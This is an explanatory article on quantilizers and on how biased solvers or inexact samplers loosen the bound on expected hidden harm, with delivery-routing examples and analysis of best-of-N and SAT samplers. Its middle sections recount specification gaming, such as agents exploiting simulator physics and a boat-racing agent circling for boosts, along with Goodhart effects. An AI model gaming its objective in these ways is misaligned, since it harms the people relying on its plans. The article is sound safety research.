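# How non-uniform sampling of near-optimal solutions weakens a quantilizer's bound on expected harm

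## What does a quantilizer promise, and why does it need a sampler?

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing actions when an AI system's objective may leave something out. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a collection of actions that people already have reason to trust, such as those a competent human might take, whereas a conventional optimizer takes the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The main result, as summarized in MIRI's *New paper*, is that the random choice limits the system's expected harm relative to that of the trusted collection. This limit applies to one particular probability distribution, so it depends on whether the program making the choice actually samples from that distribution, which is hard to do in problems such as routing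 and scheduling.

### Plans that pass the check and still do harm

Quantilizers are of particular interest for designs in which a machine proposes plans and a formal process checks them before they are carried out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives such designs three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence, at best a formal proof, that a plan meets the specification if the world behaves as modelled. For a delivery firm, the model might include the road map, the vans and the customers. The specification might forbid shifts beyond the legal limit, and the verifier would reject any timetable that included one. Usually a great many plans would pass, so the system would still need a way to choose among them, and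 a quantilizer is one candidate.

The verifier's approval is only as reliable as the model and the specification. A model gap is a place where either of them omits or misstates something that matters in the world. For example, if the firm's map lacks the weight limit on an old bridge, a route over the bridge could pass every check and the van could still damage the bridge.

Even tiny specifications can have gaps of this sort. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a short program that swaps the case of a letter and leaves every other character alone. A language model wrote a formal specification for it, and the verification tool OpenJML accepted the result. Yet the specification covered only lowercase input, for which it allowed any capital letter as output. *Spec-Harness* also reports that OpenJML accepted an empty specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) accordingly treats a verifier's acceptance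 and a specification's fidelity to what the user wanted as separate matters, to audit one after the other. Mathematicians meet the same problem. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, reported that the AI system Aristotle had proved a problem of Paul Erdős in the proof checker Lean, Kevin Buzzard replied within the hour that somebody first had to confirm the formal statement, which seemed to have an issue.

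More powerful provers do not remove the difficulty. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann expects people's trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them as automated proof grows. Ammann therefore wants tools that help people audit both. The programme began with the hope of a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme has moved £18 million towards verification tools.

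Dalrymple and colleagues propose including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. In their simplest example, the model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, so a plan proven safe inside the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and there are a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%. The bound requires an ε that holds for the plan the system actually picks. An error rate measured on ordinary plans may be far too low for a plan that ranked highest in a search through billions.

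We can expect trouble among the top-scoring plans because leaving a restriction out of a model can only add plans to those that pass. The best available score therefore stays the same or rises, and if it rises, the winning plan is one that the missing restriction would have excluded. If the shortcut over the bridge saves enough time, a program that minimizes driving time will take it every day. Dalrymple and colleagues use Goodhart's law to make the general point that a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop tracking it once a system optimizes against the measure.

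Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, collects cases from machine learning. An agent that learned a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures selected for walking speed grew long legs and fell over. Others, meant to swim or crawl, got free energy from errors in the simulator's collision mechanics and numerical integration. That last case is a model gap in the strict sense, because the search exploited errors in the simulated physics itself.

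### Taylor's rule

Taylor's proposal keeps the faulty objective but limits how strongly the system can optimize it. The base distribution, γ, is the trusted distribution over actions against which harm is measured. It might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. The proxy utility, U, is the written objective that ranks the actions. The hidden cost, c, is harm that neither U nor the model accounts for. It is never negative, and nobody needs to know what it is.

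A q-quantilizer sorts the actions by U, counts down from the best until it has covered a share q of the probability in γ, and draws from that share in proportion to γ. Its probability of choosing an action a is

- γ(a)/q, if a ranks above the cut-off;
- whatever probability remains, if a sits exactly on the cut-off;
- zero, if a ranks below it.

Setting q to 1 makes the quantilizer imitate γ. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer over the actions with nonzero probability under γ.

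Under Taylor's bound, the expected hidden cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of γ. For a 0.1-quantilizer, which draws from the top tenth, the limit is 10 times γ's expected hidden cost, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is 100 times. The bound holds because the exact rule never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does.

Suppose the delivery firm's γ is uniform over 10,000 routes, five of which cross the weak bridge, and each crossing does £100,000 of damage. Drawing from γ then costs an expected £50 a day (5/10,000 of £100,000). The bridge is a shortcut, so in the worst case all five routes rank in the top 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer would then pick one of them with probability 5/1,000, at an expected cost of £500 a day, ten times the cost of drawing from γ. A maximizer whose top route crosses the bridge would do £100,000 of damage every day.

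This guarantee is relative to γ, so it offers no protection if γ is already dangerous. It also limits only the average harm, so the van can still go over the bridge on an unlucky morning. Among all the ways of choosing that keep the same bound on expected hidden harm, quantilizing gives the highest expected proxy utility.

### Where the promise stops

A quantilizer's safety and usefulness depend on the choice of the distribution γ, and Taylor treated this as a serious limit of the method. A distribution that rarely contains harmful actions gives a low bound on expected harm, but it may also contain few good actions. Widening it to include inventive plans can also add bad ones. The method offers no way to calculate how far to widen it, because the hidden cost is by definition one that nobody wrote down.

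The bound also weakens when a quantilizer makes repeated decisions. Suppose the old bridge collapses only if a heavy van crosses it seven days in a row. A 0.1-quantilizer makes a crossing up to ten times as likely as γ does on any one day, so if it chooses afresh each morning, it can make all seven crossings up to ten million times as likely. Quantilizing the whole week's plan as a single choice restores the factor of ten, but there are far more possible weekly plans than daily ones.

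MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. If half the actions in γ bring an unrecorded benefit of £1 million and the other half an unrecorded loss of the same size, γ looks harmless on average. But a quantilizer's ranking takes account of neither, so it may happen to keep the losses and discard the benefits. The bound on cost still holds, but the cost of γ, counting harms alone, is £500,000. The bound is ten times that, £5 million, which is more than any of these actions can lose. Carey states formally that if the unrecorded part of the reward has no upper or lower limit, plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

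The practical evidence for quantilizers is less clear than the theorem. Carey tested them on three simulated tasks: a car in a valley, a hopping robot and a game of video pinball, with recorded human play as the base distribution. In each task, an ordinary reinforcement learner scored well on the stated reward but badly on the true one, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than it did. Compared with simple imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did clearly better with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball.

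Carey names two sources of error that could explain such a mismatch. The programs learned only from a sample of human play, not from the base distribution. The trained quantilizer also only approximated the distribution it was supposed to follow, while the theorem applies to a quantilizer that follows it exactly.

### From finding a plan to drawing one

With 10,000 routes, the second of these errors can be avoided, because a computer can list them all, sort them and draw one with a good random-number generator. But combinatorial optimization studies problems with a finite number of options that is far too large to list. One van can visit 20 stops in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a machine that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years to get through them. Several vans, delivery windows and drivers' breaks make the problem much harder.

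People usually start on such problems by writing down constraints rather than listing every plan. Constraints are conditions that any acceptable plan must meet. For example, every customer must get exactly one visit, and no van may carry more than its capacity. One common way to write them is as a Boolean formula, whose variables are each true or false. A variable might stand for "van 2 visits the bakery third". A satisfying assignment sets every variable so that the whole formula is true, and the problem of finding one is called SAT, short for satisfiability. Another common way is as a mixed-integer program, which has an objective to maximize or minimize and constraints that are usually linear inequalities. Some of its variables must be whole numbers, such as how many vans to send, while others may take any value, such as when each van leaves.

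A solver is a program that takes a problem in one of these forms and searches for a solution, the best solution, or a proof that none exists. A sampler instead returns a random solution, drawn with stated probabilities. The simplest standard is uniformity. *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (2014) defines a uniform generator as one that returns each of a formula's N satisfying assignments with probability exactly 1/N. *Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability* (2014) allows a generator to sometimes return no solution, provided the probability of this stays below a fixed limit less than 1.

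Quantilizing a routing problem comes down to sampling of this kind. Take γ to be uniform over all the valid plans, and add one more constraint, that total driving time must not exceed the figure that marks off the best tenth. The plans that meet it are the near-optimal set. Ties at the cut-off aside, an exact 0.1-quantilizer is a uniform sampler for that set. (Somebody also has to work out which driving time marks off the best tenth, and this requires at least an estimate of how many plans lie on either side.)

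If one can draw from γ directly, one can simply keep drawing until a plan clears the cut-off, which takes ten attempts on average for q = 0.1 and a hundred for q = 0.01. A firm with a large archive of dispatchers' past decisions could do this. But the method breaks down when γ is uniform over the plans that satisfy a large set of constraints. A random ordering of stops will almost always violate at least one of them, so this method may never find even one valid plan. It is then tempting to give the problem to a solver, which is good at finding valid plans, and use whatever it returns.

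That substitution changes what the system does. Anyone can check a solver's plan against the constraints, and all plans that pass are equally correct. But no one can tell from a single draw whether a sampler is fair, because fairness is a property of the procedure that produced the draw. A solver that returned the same valid plan every morning would be correct every time but useless as a sampler. Real solvers are seldom that extreme, but their search methods do favour some solutions over others.

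Satisficing, the older idea of accepting any option above a set standard, has the same weakness. MIRI notes that an agent that only has to reach a threshold may do so by building a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to satisfice. A solver told to find any plan in the best tenth is a satisficer. In the small example, 995 of the 1,000 plans in that tenth avoid the bridge. If the solver returns one of the other five every morning, each plan still meets the threshold, but the expected damage is £100,000 a day instead of the £500 expected under uniform sampling.

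## Why does the bound on harm depend on the largest density ratio?

A solver that returns the same bridge route every morning and a sampler that draws evenly from the best tenth both stay within the same 1,000 plans. They differ in how much more likely they make a harmful plan than the base distribution, γ, does. The selection distribution, P, is the distribution the running system actually draws from, even if its designers intended a different one. For an action a, the density ratio P(a)/γ(a) is how many times more likely a is under P than under γ. The largest ratio, R, sets the worst-case limit on expected harm.

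### One inequality

The system's expected hidden cost is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times its cost. Multiplying and dividing each term by γ(a) brings in the density ratio:

E_P[c] = Σ P(a)·c(a) = Σ γ(a)·[P(a)/γ(a)]·c(a) ≤ R·Σ γ(a)·c(a) = R·E_γ[c]

The inequality comes from replacing every ratio with the largest one, which cannot lower the sum if no cost is negative. The ratios are defined only if γ gives nonzero probability to every action the system might choose.

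Tightening this bound requires knowing more about the hidden cost. To see why, suppose the action with the largest ratio, a*, has a hidden cost of £1/γ(a*) and every other action has none. The expected cost is then £1 under γ and P(a*)/γ(a*) pounds, or £R, under P.

The same inequality also bounds probabilities. If every action in a set A has harm 1 and every other action has harm 0, expected harm is the probability of choosing an action from A, so P(A) ≤ R·γ(A). An accident that has a one-in-a-million chance under γ has at most an R-in-a-million chance under the running system.

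An exact q-quantilizer has a ratio of 1/q for every action above the cut-off, and Carey shows that the ratio is no higher for an action at the cut-off. So R is 1/q, and the general inequality becomes Taylor's bound. (If the top action alone has a probability greater than q under γ, R is less than 1/q.) Conversely, a system whose largest ratio is R has the same worst-case bound as an exact quantilizer with q = 1/R, which is the system's effective q.

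Uneven sampling within the near-optimal set always makes the effective q smaller. Suppose the set has probability q under γ, and the system never chooses anything outside it. The system's probabilities over the set add up to 1 while γ's add up to q, so the average ratio across the set, weighted by γ, is 1/q. If some plans have ratios below this average, others must have ratios above it. R therefore equals 1/q only if the system samples every plan in the set in proportion to its probability under γ.

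### A million plans

Suppose the delivery firm now plans the whole fleet's day at once, and γ is uniform over 1,000,000 valid plans. The firm wants a 0.01-quantilizer, so the near-optimal set is the best 10,000 plans. Ten of these exploit a gap in the model, such as the missing weight limit on the bridge, and each does £100,000 of damage. No other plan has any hidden cost.

A draw from γ selects one of the ten harmful plans with probability 10 in 1,000,000, at an expected cost of £1 a day. The exact quantilizer selects one with probability 10 in 10,000, at an expected cost of £100 a day. This equals the bound because all the harmful plans are in the near-optimal set.

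Now suppose the firm uses a solver whose search ends at one of the ten harmful plans half the time, each equally often. Otherwise it picks evenly among the remaining 9,990. Every plan it returns is in the best 10,000 and passes the verifier. But each harmful plan now has a probability of 0.05, compared with 0.000001 under γ, so R is 50,000. The expected cost is £50,000 a day, 500 times that of the exact quantilizer.

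The solver's effective q is 0.00002, or 20 plans out of a million. An exact quantilizer with that q would draw evenly from the 20 best plans, and if the ten harmful ones were among them, it too would cost £50,000 a day. The solver has the same worst-case limit, but half its plans come from anywhere in the best 10,000, whereas the exact quantilizer would always deliver one of the 20 best.

R limits only the worst case, and the actual expected cost depends on which plans the solver returns most often. If its search tended to end at ten harmless plans instead, R would still be 50,000, but the expected cost would be about £50, half that of the exact quantilizer. The firm could not rely on this, because it does not know which plans are harmful.

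| Way of choosing | R | Effective q | Bound (R × £1) | Actual expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from γ | 1 | 1 | £1 | £1 |
| Exact 0.01-quantilizer | 100 | 0.01 | £100 | £100 |
| Solver that favours the ten harmful plans | 50,000 | 0.00002 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Solver that favours ten harmless plans | 50,000 | 0.00002 | £50,000 | about £50 |
| Program that always returns the same harmful plan | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | £1,000,000 | £100,000 |

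In the last row, the bound is ten times the actual harm. The two would be equal only if a single plan caused all the hidden harm, but here it is split among ten plans.

### What Taylor and Carey prove about other strategies

Taylor's optimality result follows from the tightness of the bound. Suppose the designers require the system's expected cost to be at most 1/q times that of γ for every non-negative cost function. Since any single action might carry all the cost, this is equivalent to capping each action's probability P(a) at γ(a)/q. To maximize expected proxy utility under these caps, the system gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. The resulting distribution is a q-quantilizer.

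Carey extends the analysis to an arbitrary strategy, meaning any assignment of probabilities to actions. True performance is now the sum of the written reward U and an unwritten, implicit reward. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations, and Carey assumes that their implicit reward averages at least −L, for some known L. If the implicit reward is never positive, it is the negative of the hidden cost, and a q-quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected U minus L/q.

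For an arbitrary strategy, Carey replaces q with an effective q, the smallest value of γ(a)/P(a) among the actions the strategy might choose, which equals 1/R. The theorem states that, for some implicit reward consistent with the assumption about L, the strategy does no better than an exact quantilizer with that q is guaranteed to do. The proof puts all the loss on the action with the largest density ratio, which gives an expected loss of L/q. It then shows that the exact quantilizer gives the top-ranked actions at least as much probability as the strategy does, so the strategy cannot compensate with higher proxy utility.

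A biased solver therefore never offers a better combination of expected utility and bound on expected harm than an exact quantilizer with the solver's effective q. In the example, the firm would do at least as well on both measures by sampling uniformly from the 20 best plans, if it had a way to do so.

The bound disappears if the system gives any probability to an action that has none under γ, because the implicit loss from that action can be arbitrarily large without affecting the average under γ. This matters if γ is a record of dispatchers' past decisions, since a solver may well propose a plan that no dispatcher has used. The plan need not be bad, but the record puts no limit on its implicit loss.

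The same problem arises when choices are continuous. If a van can leave at any instant between six and seven, a smooth base distribution gives each exact instant a probability of zero, so a program that always chooses one instant has no bound on its expected harm. Carey points out that this problem affects algorithms that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy reward and similarity to human behaviour. Many of these algorithms still settle on a single action, even though they may look cautious. If such a program settled on one of a million equally likely plans, its R would be a million.

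### The sign and range of the hidden cost

All of this assumes that unrecorded effects are only ever harmful, because hidden benefits can mask the harms in γ.

Carey shows that a limit on the benefits is enough to rescue the guarantee, although in a weaker form. Suppose no action has an implicit reward above b. Then b minus the implicit reward is never negative, so one can treat it as a cost. Its average under γ is at most L + b, and its average under a q-quantilizer is therefore at most (L + b)/q. Subtracting b again gives a limit on the quantilizer's expected hidden loss:

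L/q + b·(1 − q)/q

With L at £1 and q at 0.01, the limit is £100 if actions have no hidden benefits and £595 if they can have hidden benefits of up to £5. Even small benefits loosen the bound considerably, because each pound of benefit in γ could offset a pound of harm.

Quantilizing stops being the best strategy if harms are bounded but benefits are not. Suppose no action can do more than C of hidden damage. Choosing the action with the highest U then guarantees that action's U minus C, while imitating γ guarantees γ's average U minus L. Carey's proof splits any other strategy into a part that copies γ and a remainder in which every action might do the full damage C. The strategy's guarantee is then at most a weighted average of the guarantees from maximizing U and imitating γ, so it cannot beat the better of the two.

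If hidden losses and gains can both be arbitrarily large, every strategy except imitating γ loses its guarantee, because it chooses some action more often than γ does and another less often. A huge hidden loss on the first action and a huge hidden gain on the second can cancel out in expectation under γ but still give the strategy an arbitrarily large expected loss.

The theorems therefore suit a delivery firm fairly well if it worries about broken bridges and late medicines, and an ordinary route is unlikely to do enormous unrecorded good. They suit open-ended tasks less well, because if a company asks an AI system for a business strategy, that strategy could easily have large unrecorded effects, both good and harmful.

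### Choosing from several draws

If the firm can draw plans from γ, it can keep R low without working out the cut-off or counting the plans. It draws N plans, ranks them by U and picks one at random from the best k. This keeps every density ratio at or below N/k.

The proof takes the draws one at a time. Whatever the other draws turn out to be, the i-th draw has at most a 1/k chance of becoming the final choice: exactly 1/k if it ranks among the best k, and zero if it does not. The i-th draw is plan a with probability γ(a). So the probability that it is plan a and also becomes the final choice is at most γ(a)/k. Adding this up over all N draws gives

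P(a) ≤ (N/k)·γ(a)

This argument does not depend on U, so R is at most N/k even if the ranking is badly wrong or maliciously chosen. The draws also do not have to be independent, as long as each follows γ.

With k = 1 the procedure is best-of-N sampling, a common way to improve a language model's output. The model generates N answers to a prompt, and a reward model trained to predict the quality of answers selects the one with the highest score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that the density ratio is at most N in this case.

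In the million-plan example, choosing the best of 100 draws gives an R of at most 100, the same as for the exact 0.01-quantilizer. If the ten harmful plans rank first to tenth, the expected cost of choosing this way is just under £100. If they rank just inside the best 10,000, the expected cost is about £37, because a batch that includes one of them often also includes a better plan.

Best-of-100 only approximates a quantilizer. In 37% of batches, none of the 100 draws is in the best 1% of γ, so the firm gets a plan from outside it. Drawing 1,000 plans and picking at random from the best ten has the same limit on R, but gives a plan outside the best 1% only about 12% of the time. With more computing time, the firm can raise N and k in proportion and approximate the quantilizer more closely without loosening the bound.

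Raising N alone is riskier. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems, using an imperfect reward model to choose the answers. As N grew, accuracy first improved and then declined, while the reward model's scores remained high. They also prove that in some cases best-of-N must eventually deteriorate this way. A reward model can be accurate on typical answers and still overrate a few rare ones, and with a large enough N, best-of-N starts to choose those rare answers. Their alternative method limits how far its choices can move from the language model's usual answers, and its accuracy did not fall as N increased. The mechanism is the one that R measures, although wrong answers to maths problems are very different from damaged bridges.

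The N/k limit applies only to plans used exactly as drawn from γ. Suppose the firm's program improves each drawn plan by swapping stops as long as each swap saves time. Many starting plans can lead to the same improved plan, whose probability is then the sum of theirs. If 50,000 of the million plans led to one particular plan, its density ratio would be 50,000 after a single draw.

### How long drawing takes

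The N/k limit holds however rare good plans are, but when they are very rare, the procedure stops being useful because it almost never finds one. The chance that at least one of N draws falls in the best fraction q of plans is at most N·q. If q is one in a billion and the firm makes 1,000 draws, its chance of seeing a near-optimal plan is at most one in a million.

Drawing until a plan clears the cut-off takes 1/q draws on average, and no other rule for accepting or rejecting draws can reduce this average. Goc and Flamich (2024) prove this in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, a paper on data compression. Their result covers any program that looks at draws from a base distribution one by one and decides when to stop based on the draws so far. If the program's output is to follow a target distribution exactly, the average number of draws must be at least the largest density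 ratio between the target and the base, which is 1/q for an exact quantilizer.

Their proof is short. Let T be the number of draws the program examines, and let A be any set of plans. For the program to stop at draw t with a plan from A, it must still be running when it reaches draw t, and draw t must fall in A. Whether it is still running depends only on the earlier draws, so the probability of both is Pr(T ≥ t)·γ(A). Adding these probabilities up over all t gives

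P(A) ≤ γ(A)·E[T]

where E[T] is the average number of draws. No set of plans can therefore have a density ratio above E[T]. Goc and Flamich extend the result to programs that may go back and return an earlier draw, as best-of-N does.

The inequality limits speed, but it also works as a safety guarantee, because the time spent searching caps the harm the search can add. If a program chooses only among draws from γ and examines 100 of them on average, its R is at most 100, whatever rule it uses to choose.

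The firm can achieve this minimum by drawing plans until one clears the cut-off, if it knows where the cut-off is. This method is a form of rejection sampling. Flamich and Wells (2024) note in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* that the number of draws in rejection sampling follows a geometric distribution whose average is the largest density ratio. The number of draws therefore varies a good deal, but it exceeds five times the average less than 1% of the time.

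Accepting a small error does not help much either. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) shows how to save draws if the output only has to be close to the target. As Flamich and Wells describe the method, the program sets a maximum number of draws in advance and returns a random one if it accepts none. It also leaves out the parts of the target where the density ratio is extreme. This saves many draws when a few outcomes have very large ratios and the rest have modest ones. But a quantilizer's ratio is 1/q across the whole near-optimal set, so it has no small extreme part to leave out. Since N draws contain a near-optimal plan with probability at most N·q, even a program that succeeds only half the time needs at least 1/(2q) draws.

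These limits apply to programs that learn about plans only by drawing them. A program might do better if it also had a mathematical description of the target. Flamich and Wells study this possibility for restricted Boltzmann machines, simple neural networks that assign a probability to every string of M bits. The base distribution is uniform over the strings, so R is at most 2^M. The program receives the network's parameters and can draw from the base as many times as it needs.

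Ideally, the running time would grow as a polynomial in log R, which is at most M. With 100 bits, that could mean thousands of steps, while rejection sampling might need about 2^100 draws. Flamich and Wells prove that no program can run this fast for all such networks unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomized programs could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Researchers usually assume that RP and NP are not equal. The result holds even if the output only has to be within a total variation distance of 1/12 of the target, which means the two distributions may differ by up to 1/12 in the probability they give to any event.

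This describes the worst case, and a particular routing problem may be much easier. Hashing-based samplers, for instance, take advantage of this by querying a SAT solver about the constraints, so the minimum number of draws does not apply to them.

Density ratios also limit how fast a system can learn. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses training a language model from an existing base model, with a penalty for straying from it. The coverage coefficient is the largest density ratio between the best model under this penalty and the base model. In the hardest case, a single answer earns a high reward and the base model hardly ever produces it. An algorithm can either draw from the base model until the answer turns up, which takes about as many draws as the coverage coefficient, or search through the model's possible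 settings, which takes time exponential in the number of parameters. Letting the algorithm draw from adjusted versions of the model does not remove the difficulty.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the coverage coefficient, so learning is practical when the base model already writes good answers fairly often. Their theorems cover a simple family of models in which training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features. They also note that optimization and sampling are about equally hard when the set of options is convex (roughly, without gaps or dents), but not in general. A list of separate delivery plans is not convex, so a fast solver for a routing problem does not guarantee that a fast sampler exists.

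### When q is extremely small

Exact sampling seems to matter little when q is tiny, because the bound is then very weak even for a perfect quantilizer. At q = 2^-100, a perfect quantilizer may do 1.3 × 10^30 times as much expected harm as γ. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (RyanCarey, 2021) makes a related point about language models such as GPT-3. One can model them as quantilizers because they produce human-like text, but the relevant q is the probability that a human would write the prompt, which is so low that any guarantee is very weak.

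A numerical example supports the objection. Suppose a harmful plan does £100,000 of damage and the firm wants the bound on expected damage to be below £1 a day. At q = 2^-100, the probability of drawing a harmful plan from γ would have to be below about 8 × 10^-36. The firm could not establish this by testing, because if m draws from γ include no harmful plans, it can be 95% confident only that the probability is below about 3/m. It would need nearly 4 × 10^35 draws without a harmful plan.

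A mathematical argument might succeed where testing cannot. Suppose a plan drawn from γ consists of several hundred yes-or-no choices, each decided by a fair coin toss, and harm requires 150 particular choices to come out in one particular way. Then a plan from γ is harmful with probability 2^-150, and a plan from a quantilizer with q = 2^-100 is harmful with probability at most 2^-50, or about one in 10^15. But this argument requires knowing what a harmful plan looks like, and a model gap is usually something the modellers overlooked.

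The objection is right for values of q like this, but exact sampling may still be useful in other cases where sampling is hard. The strength of the guarantee depends on the density ratio relative to γ, while the running time depends on the ratio relative to the distribution the program can draw from, and these two ratios can be very different.

Suppose γ is uniform over the valid plans, but the firm can draw only random orderings of stops, of which one in 2^60 is valid. A 0.01-quantilizer then has an R of 100 relative to γ, and if γ has an expected cost of £1 a day, the quantilizer has a useful guarantee of at most £100 a day. But to get one plan by drawing orderings, the firm would need about 100 × 2^60 attempts, which would take more than 3,600 years at a billion a second. The firm will use a solver instead, and if that solver is as biased as the one in the example, the expected cost rises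 from £100 to £50,000 a day.

The firm might avoid using the solver by starting from a better base distribution. A program trained to imitate good dispatchers would produce valid plans most of the time, and if one in a hundred of its plans is good enough, 100 draws will usually find one. The imitator would have to be about as safe as the dispatchers, and the firm would still be unlikely to find any plan that the imitator almost never produces.

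## How does a sampler with bounded multiplicative error keep the guarantee?

An inexact sampler can still keep a useful bound on harm if it never returns any plan much more often than it should. Computer scientists have built samplers with a proven limit of this kind, and some handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

Let Q be the distribution of the exact q-quantilizer and P the distribution the running system draws from. The system has a multiplicative error of ε if every plan's probability is within a factor of 1 + ε of its target:

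Q(a)/(1 + ε) ≤ P(a) ≤ (1 + ε)·Q(a)

The exact quantilizer never gives a plan more than γ(a)/q, so the right-hand inequality leads to

P(a) ≤ (1 + ε)·Q(a) ≤ (1 + ε)·γ(a)/q

The largest density ratio, R, is therefore at most (1 + ε)/q, so the expected hidden cost is at most (1 + ε)/q times the expected hidden cost under γ. The effective q is at least q/(1 + ε).

In the million-plan example, sampling from γ costs an expected £1 a day, and the exact 0.01-quantilizer costs £100. With ε = 0.8, the limit is £180. The sampler reaches this limit by picking each of the ten harmful plans with probability 1.8 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the exact quantilizer, which gives a total probability of harm of 18 in 10,000.

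### The upper and lower sides of the error

The proof uses only the upper limit on P(a), so a sampler can leave out some plans without breaking the guarantee, provided it stays within that limit. With ε = 0.8, it could omit 4,444 of the 10,000 near-optimal plans and draw evenly from the other 5,556, and the expected cost would still be at most £180. The firm could lose proxy utility, though, if the omitted plans were the best ones.

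The lower limit on P(a) prevents this. Let U be the number of minutes a plan saves beyond the cut-off, which is never negative in the near-optimal set. Replacing each P(a) with its lower limit shows that the sampler's expected U is at least 1/(1 + ε) times the exact quantilizer's. If the exact quantilizer saves an average of 40 minutes beyond the cut-off, a sampler with ε = 0.8 saves an average of at least 22.

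A lower limit alone gives almost no protection against harm. If the only guarantee is that each plan's probability is at least 1/1.8 of its uniform value, these minimums add up to 56%, and the other 44% can all go to one harmful plan. The expected cost could then be about £44,500 a day. An "almost-uniform" sampler has both an upper and a lower limit, while a "near-uniform" one has only the lower. *Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability*, which presents a near-uniform sampler called UniWit, leaves open whether the two notions can be reduced to each other.

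### Drawing a plan from a random cell

UniGen, the algorithm introduced in *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator*, has both limits. It relies on random parity constraints, also called XOR constraints. To make one, the program tosses a coin for each variable in the formula to decide whether to include it, then tosses one more to choose "even" or "odd". A solution meets the constraint if the number of included variables that are true matches that choice.

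Each constraint keeps about half the solutions, so m constraints divide them into 2^m cells of roughly equal size, and the coin tosses select one of these cells. Every solution has the same chance, 1/2^m, of being in the selected cell. The cells that any three different solutions fall into are also independent, which is enough to show that cell sizes are rarely far from the average.

UniGen's published tests used ε = 6, for which the paper's formulas give cells of about 40 solutions. If the near-optimal set has 62 plans or fewer, the solver lists them all and the program picks one at random, so the sampling is exactly uniform. Otherwise, an approximate counter estimates the size of the set, and the program works out how many constraints it needs. For 10,000 plans it needs about eight, since 10,000/2⁸ is about 39.

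The solver then lists the plans in the selected cell. After it finds each plan, the program adds a clause that rules that plan out, and the solver searches again until it proves that no plans are left or exceeds the limit. If the cell has between 26 and 62 plans, the program picks one with a random-number generator. Otherwise, it makes a new set of constraints with one more constraint than before. After four failed attempts, it reports a failure.

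Listing every plan in the cell cancels the solver's bias, because the program then picks from the list at random. The solver may always find bridge plans first, but that affects only the order of the list. If the program instead took the first plan the solver found, it would choose a bridge plan whenever the selected cell contained one. With 256 cells, the selected cell would contain at least one of the ten harmful plans up to 10/256 of the time, for an expected cost of up to £3,900 a day. Choosing a cell at random therefore removes much of the solver bias that cost £50,000 a day, and listing all the cell's plans removes most of the rest.

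The work also grows slowly with the number of solutions. *Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability* mentions hardware-testing problems with around 2¹⁰⁰ solutions. UniGen would need about 95 parity constraints for one, and the solver would still list only about 40 solutions. The search is the hard part, because each call to the solver may take a very long time.

Slow listings can affect the guarantee as well as the speed. The theorem assumes that every listing finishes, but in the published tests, the program replaced the constraints and tried again if a listing took more than 2,500 seconds. If some plans tend to make their cells slow to list, discarding slow cells makes the sampler return those plans less often and others more often, by an amount that nobody has bounded.

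### The theorem and the effect of retrying

For a formula with N solutions and any ε above 1.71, UniGen's main theorem states that a run returns any given solution with probability between 1/((1 + ε)(N − 1)) and (1 + ε)/(N − 1). A run succeeds with probability at least 0.62.

The limit of 1.71 comes from the proof, in which the upper factor is

1 + ε = (1 + κ)·(2.23 + 0.48/(1 − κ)²)

Here κ describes how much cell sizes may vary. Even as κ approaches zero, the factor stays above 2.71, partly because a plan gets several chances to be in an accepted cell as the program tries different numbers of constraints. Approaching this limit also takes more computation, because the solver has to list every solution in a cell, and reducing ε from 6 to 2 increases the typical cell from about 40 solutions to about 1,000.

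These probabilities are for a single run, which may fail. If the firm reruns UniGen until it succeeds, each plan's probability becomes its single-run probability divided by the chance of success, which is at least 0.62. The upper factor can therefore rise from 1 + ε to (1 + ε)/0.62. With ε = 6, this raises the factor from 7 to 11.3 and the limit on expected cost from £700 to £1,129 a day.

This calculation assumes that each rerun starts from scratch. UniGen normally saves time by keeping the approximate count from one run to the next, but a bad count would then affect every rerun. The firm could avoid the problem by using a dispatcher's plan, drawn from γ, whenever UniGen fails. This adds at most 0.38 × £1, or 38p, to the £700. In the published tests, at least 98% of runs succeeded on every formula for which the paper gives a rate, so retrying probably loosens the bound much less than the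 theorem allows.

UniSamp, the algorithm in Delannoy and Meel's *On Almost-Uniform Generation of SAT Solutions* (2022), removes both limitations. Its guarantee holds for every ε above zero and is conditional on the run succeeding, so restarting after a failed run does not weaken it.

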